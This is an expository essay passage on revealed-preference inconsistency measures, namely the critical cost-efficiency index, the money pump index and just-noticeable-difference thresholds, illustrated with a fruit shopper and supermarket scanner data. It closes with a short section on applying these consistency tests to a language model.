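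With e = 0.95, the fruit shopper's January budget is $95, which still covers the February basket at $90. The cycle remains until her budget falls below $90, so her CCEI is 0.9. The February comparison would hold until e fell below 0.8, but breaking one comparison is enough to break the cycle. For a single cycle, 1 − CCEI is therefore the smallest gap between the budget and the price of the other basket, as a share of the budget. When there are many cycles, every one must be broken, so 1 − CCEI is the largest of these smallest gaps. The same rule sets the margin an agent needs against an exploiter who can only charge for trades.

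Echenique, Lee and Shum proposed the money pump index in 2011. Kader (2026), in *Tractable Estimation of the Money Pump Index*, defines it for one cycle as the sum of the savings the shopper turned down, divided by her total spending in that cycle. For the fruit shopper, this is

($10 + $20) / ($100 + $100) = 15%.

If she spends the same amount each time, the index is the cycle average as a share of one budget. Otherwise it is an average weighted toward the larger purchases.

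The two measures can differ widely. Suppose apples and oranges both cost $2.50 a pound in January. Both baskets would then cost $100, so the January leg is worth nothing, although it still counts as a comparison under GARP. Any reduction in the January budget breaks the cycle, which gives the shopper a perfect CCEI of 1. But she still turned down a $20 saving in February, so her money pump index is 10%.

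Both measures use only the least that each exchange could have been worth to the shopper. She might have been willing to pay $50 to exchange one basket for the other, and would then need a larger margin than either measure gives.

### A shopper who cannot tell baskets apart

A shopper with a utility function could still violate GARP because she doesn't notice small differences between baskets. Dziewulski (2018), in *Just-noticeable difference as a behavioural foundation of the critical cost-efficiency index*, proves that the CCEI measures how large the unnoticed differences must be to explain the violations. He assumes that she always notices when a basket grows by a factor of λ or more, and represents her preferences with an interval order.

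Suppose λ is 1.1. In January, the shopper could have bought a February basket enlarged by 10% for $99. She bought the January basket instead, so she can't have found the enlarged basket noticeably better. But the enlarged basket is noticeably better than the ordinary February basket, so she truly prefers the January basket to the February one. In February, an enlarged January basket would have cost $88, so by the same argument she truly prefers the February basket to the January one. These two preferences contradict each other, so a threshold of 10% doesn't explain her purchases.

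If λ is 1.12, the enlarged February basket would have cost $100.80 in January. She couldn't have afforded it, so her January purchase no longer reveals which basket she prefers, and the contradiction disappears. The lowest threshold that works is 100/90, or about 1.11, which is 1 divided by her CCEI. In general, the threshold, like the reduction in budgets, has to be large enough to remove one leg from every cycle.

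Dziewulski's other paper, *Eliciting the Just-Noticeable Difference*, uses a semiorder, in which noticeable steps add up. For each leg of a cycle, Dziewulski counts the number of times, k, that the rejected basket could grow by a factor of λ while the shopper could still afford it. If k is 2, she turned down a basket two noticeable steps better than the rejected one, so the basket she bought was at worst indistinguishable from that enlarged basket. Each leg therefore contributes k strict steps and one step that may be indifferent.

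A closed chain in a semiorder must have fewer strict steps than indifferent ones. In a cycle of n purchases, this means

**k₁ + k₂ + … + kₙ < n.**

The number of noticeable steps must average less than one per purchase, so a strong leg can no longer hide behind a weak one.

Dziewulski's own two-purchase example has the fruit shopper's proportions, with one bundle at 9/10 of a budget and the other at 4/5. Here is the count for three possible thresholds:

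| Threshold λ | Steps at 9/10 of the budget | Steps at 4/5 of the budget | Total | Below 2? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.10 | 1 | 2 | 3 | No |
| 1.115 | 0 | 2 | 2 | No |
| 1.12 | 0 | 1 | 1 | Yes |

A threshold of 1.115 breaks the weaker leg, so an interval order could explain the purchases, but a semiorder could not, because the stronger leg still contains two noticeable steps. Those two steps become unaffordable when 0.8 × λ² exceeds 1, which requires λ to be greater than √(5/4), or about 1.118.

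This threshold reflects the cycle's average only roughly, because k counts whole steps. The geometric mean of 0.9 and 0.8 is 0.849, so if fractions of a step counted, the shopper would need a threshold of 1/0.849, or about 1.18. Dziewulski shows that if λ is the lowest threshold that works, the geometric mean in the worst cycle lies between 1/λ² and 1/λ, which here are 0.8 and 0.894. A 12% threshold can therefore correspond to an average saving of about 11% to 20%.

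A threshold can explain a shopper's purchase record without protecting her from money pumps. In both of Dziewulski's models, she may buy any basket that has no noticeably better alternative, even if it is slightly worse than another. To be protected when she trades, she also needs a rule of keeping what she has unless the alternative is noticeably better.

### The groceries of 494 households

Three studies, one by Echenique, Lee and Shum, one by Dziewulski and one by Kader, analysed the same supermarket scanner records, the Stanford Basket Dataset. The records cover 494 households and 375 goods, with 26 observations per household, which Dziewulski describes as monthly totals and Kader as weekly ones. Dziewulski and Kader both found that 396 households, or 80%, violated GARP.

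The table gives the size of those violations, converted from Dziewulski's figures. Each column ranks the 396 households separately.

| Household | Weakest leg (1 − CCEI) | Semiorder threshold | Money pump index of the worst cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25th percentile | 2.4% | 4.4% | 4.9% |
| Median | 4.4% | 7.1% | 8.0% |
| 75th percentile | 7.4% | 11.8% | 12.7% |
| Most inconsistent | 31.3% | 45.6% | 40.1% |

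The median household would need to overlook differences of about 7% in the size of a basket. Dziewulski compares this with the just-noticeable differences psychologists have measured for physical sensations, which range from 1.7% for cold to 25% for bitter tastes. He warns against reading much into the comparison, since a basket of groceries isn't a single sensation.

The last column is the most useful for setting a trading margin. If a household spends about the same amount each time, a margin of 8% of that amount would stop the worst recorded cycle for half the inconsistent households. Together with the 98 households that had no cycle, that is about 60% of the whole sample. A margin of 12.7% would raise the share to about 80%. The weakest legs are only a little over half as large as these margins, so a household that set its margin from the CCEI would often set it too low to stop an exploiter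 who can pay as well as charge.

The three measures also rank households differently. The semiorder threshold and the worst-cycle index put them in almost the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.97, but each has a correlation of about 0.8 with the CCEI. We would expect this if the threshold and the worst-cycle index depend on averages and the CCEI depends on weakest legs.

Random errors could explain some of these violations. Dziewulski assumed that each household had a true utility function but missed differences of a random size at each purchase. He then tested whether the threshold needed to explain the household's record was too large to be a likely result of chance. Chance could explain about 61% of the violations if the missed differences average 2%, and 92% if they average 4%. To explain every household's record, they would have to average more than 10%. The test tends to miss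 real violations, so chance probably explains less than these figures suggest. The test also can't show whether a household would repeat a mistake, because households rarely, if ever, face exactly the same prices and budget twice.

The 2018 paper applies the CCEI's threshold to an online experiment with 1,182 Dutch adults, which Choi and colleagues reported in 2014. Each person divided 25 budgets between two assets, each of which paid out in a different one of two equally likely events. Again, about 80% violated GARP. The median person needed a threshold of 7.5%, but one in ten needed 48% or more. When Dziewulski let the threshold vary from choice to choice, the median person's average threshold fell to 0.5%. A few of the 25 choices probably caused most of that person's inconsistency.

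The experimenters drew prices at random, which gave each person many chances to contradict an earlier choice. If grocery prices change little between periods, a household may have few such chances, even if its preferences are badly circular. The comparison therefore doesn't show that people are less consistent with assets than with food.

Choi and colleagues also found that a person one standard deviation more consistent than average had 15–19% more household wealth. Inconsistency may cost people money, or whatever makes people careful in an experiment may also make them careful with money.

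### Averaging over all the cycles

A household with 26 purchases may have an enormous number of cycles, since even 25 purchases allow about 1.18 trillion possible cycles of length ten alone. The worst cycle is fairly easy to find, and Smeulders and colleagues adapted Karp's algorithm to do this in 2013. Echenique, Lee and Shum wanted the mean or median over all cycles, which is much harder to calculate, so they used only cycles of two, three or four purchases.

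Kader estimates the mean over cycles of every length by sampling. His method goes like this:

1. Put the household's purchases in a random order.
2. Take every run of consecutive purchases, and close it into a cycle by returning from the last purchase to the first.
3. Add every pair of purchases that aren't next to each other in the order. With 26 purchases, this makes 625 cycles in all.
4. Keep the cycles that violate GARP and record the money pump index of each.
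5. Repeat with new random orders and take a weighted average.

The weights are necessary because short cycles appear more often than long ones. With 26 purchases, every pair appears in every ordering, but a particular three-purchase cycle appears in only about one ordering in 217. Kader divides each cycle's contribution by how often cycles of its length appear, so that all cycles count equally.

He illustrates this with three purchases that form three cycles. Two have length two, with indices of 25% and 12.5%, and one has length three, with an index of 20%. The true mean is 19.2%. The two shorter cycles appear in all six possible orderings and the longer one in three, so an unweighted average would give 19.0%. The weights restore the correct figure. Without them, the error could be much larger with longer cycles and more purchases.

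On the supermarket data, the estimated mean index averages 6.07% across the inconsistent households, compared with 6.10% using the short-cycle method of Echenique, Lee and Shum. The random sampling estimates stabilized after 1,200 orderings for 354 of the 396 households. Kader also checked his estimates on the 75 households whose best and worst cycles have the same index, so that the true mean is known, and they matched it exactly. Ignoring long cycles therefore barely changed the average for these records, although it might distort the results for longer ones.

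A margin would have to stop the worst cycles, because an exploiter has no reason to choose an average one. The worst cycles have a mean index of 9.4%, compared with a typical 6%. Both percentages are shares of spending within a cycle. They can't be added up across a household's cycles, because the same purchase may belong to many of them.

### Wasted money and changing tastes

Echenique (2021) argues that the CCEI is hard to interpret and questions whether a score of 0.9 means that someone wasted 10% of their income, as economists often read it. He also shows that an agent can get a better score than another agent whose preferences are more stable.

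The fruit shopper's purchases show why "10% wasted" is misleading. If she truly likes the February basket a little better, she overspent by just over $10 in January, about 5% of the $200 she spent in total, and may have wasted nothing in February. But she could have bought the same two baskets in the opposite months for $90 + $80 = $170, or 15% less. Lanier and colleagues measure inefficiency over the whole record and show that their measure, as a share of total spending, is a version of the CCEI.

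Polisson and Quah defend a narrower reading. A CCEI of 0.9 means that for some utility function the shopper never overspent by more than about 10% on any one purchase, and that for every utility function she overspent by almost 10% at least once. The index therefore measures her worst purchase under the utility function most favourable to her, and we can infer little from it about her total loss.

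The measure of inconsistency deliberately excludes what a shopper could have saved by switching purchases between months. Suppose she buys one unit of each of two foods in the first month, when each costs $1 per unit, and two units of each in the second, when each costs $2. She spends $2 + $8 = $10, but would have spent only $8 if she had bought the larger amount in the cheaper month. The second purchase might have been for a festival, though, and then it would not be irrational. Her choices also satisfy the generalized axiom of revealed preference (GARP), because the larger basket would have cost $4 in the first month, more than the $2 she spent.

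Dziewulski seems to have changed his mind about reading the CCEI as a share of wasted wealth. In 2018 he wrote that this reading gave the index an appealing economic interpretation, but in the abstract of the published version he describes the index as ad hoc and lacking one. His just-noticeable difference is meant to provide that interpretation.

The CCEI can easily misrank shoppers by the severity of their inconsistencies. Suppose one shopper turns down savings of 10% on both legs of a cycle, and another turns down 8% on one leg and 50% on the other. The second shopper has the better CCEI (0.92, compared with 0.9), but with equal budgets her money pump index is worse (29%, compared with 10%).

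The test can also miss a complete change of taste. Suppose a shopper spends $100 on apples in January and $100 on oranges in February because she has come to hate apples. If apples became more expensive and oranges cheaper between the two purchases, each basket would have cost more than $100 in the other month. The purchases then don't show which basket she preferred in either month, and she gets a perfect score. A shopper whose tastes shifted only slightly could fail if prices moved the other way.

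Despite these objections, *Ever since Ellsberg* (2026) uses the index, partly because economists can calculate it for many theories of choice. The paper reports broadly the same conclusions with an alternative measure based on distance.

Better indices can't solve some further problems with supermarket records. Polisson and Quah point out that researchers usually see only a fraction of what a consumer buys. The records also show when a household bought its food but not when it ate it, so a family that fills its freezer during a sale may look inconsistent the following month. If two people with different tastes take turns doing the shopping, their combined record may look inconsistent even though each of them is consistent. The 6% and 8% figures therefore mix real preference cycles with ordinary changes in what households want, and probably overstate the size of the stable cycles.

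### Why money pumps are rarely seen

The money pump index describes what someone could have earned from these households' purchases, although no exploiter was trading with them. One way of earning it wouldn't have hurt them. A trader could buy the February basket in January for $90 and sell it to the fruit shopper in February for $100. He could also buy a January basket at February prices, for $80, and sell it to her for $100 the next time January's prices return. He would make $30 by storing fruit, and she would pay the same as in the shop.

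He can make her worse off only if she is willing to pay for both exchanges at the same prices. If her tastes really changed between January and February, he can sell her one exchange each time they change, and she gets something she wants.

Even a real cycle may not be worth exploiting. If a household spends $400 a month on groceries, a two-month cycle with an index of 6% is worth $48 to an exploiter, before he pays to find it, collect the food and deliver the replacement. He also has to know the household's preferences in advance, whereas the economists needed 26 observations to find the cycles afterwards. And he needs to get the food back uneaten and in a condition to trade again.

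People also notice the pump, as Lichtenstein's student did after a single round. Competition partly protects those who don't. If a second dean offered the job candidate the same exchanges for $1, the first could no longer charge $20. The candidate would still repeat the cycle, but she would pay much less for each exchange. A dishonest seller usually has simpler options than a pump, such as one badly overpriced sale.

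Some pumps may go unrecognised because no single person runs them. Someone who sells a car, misses it, buys a similar one and then tires of that may lose money to three different dealers, each of whom sees an ordinary sale. The rarity of obvious pumps is therefore weak evidence that people's preferences contain no cycles. It is better evidence that exploiters seldom find such cycles profitable, which makes a large margin harder to justify for an ordinary shopper.

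### Testing a language model

The same tests apply to a language model. An experimenter can ask it to divide a budget between two goods at 25 different sets of prices, then calculate its CCEI, which would have the same meaning as for a person. But a high score would not show that the model has anything like a preference, since a model that always spends half its budget on each good satisfies GARP perfectly whether or not it has one. The experimenter can also put the same question to the model hundreds of times, with no memory of its earlier answers, which is impossible with supermarket records. Averaging those answers would separate random error from stable cycles. Asking what the model would pay for each swap would give the values needed for Karp's algorithm, and so the margin. That margin could matter more than it does for a shopper, because a model that trades digital goods and keeps no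 memory between offers would lack some of the protections that make pumps rare. The goods never spoil, offers cost almost nothing, and the model would not notice that it had been through the same cycle before.
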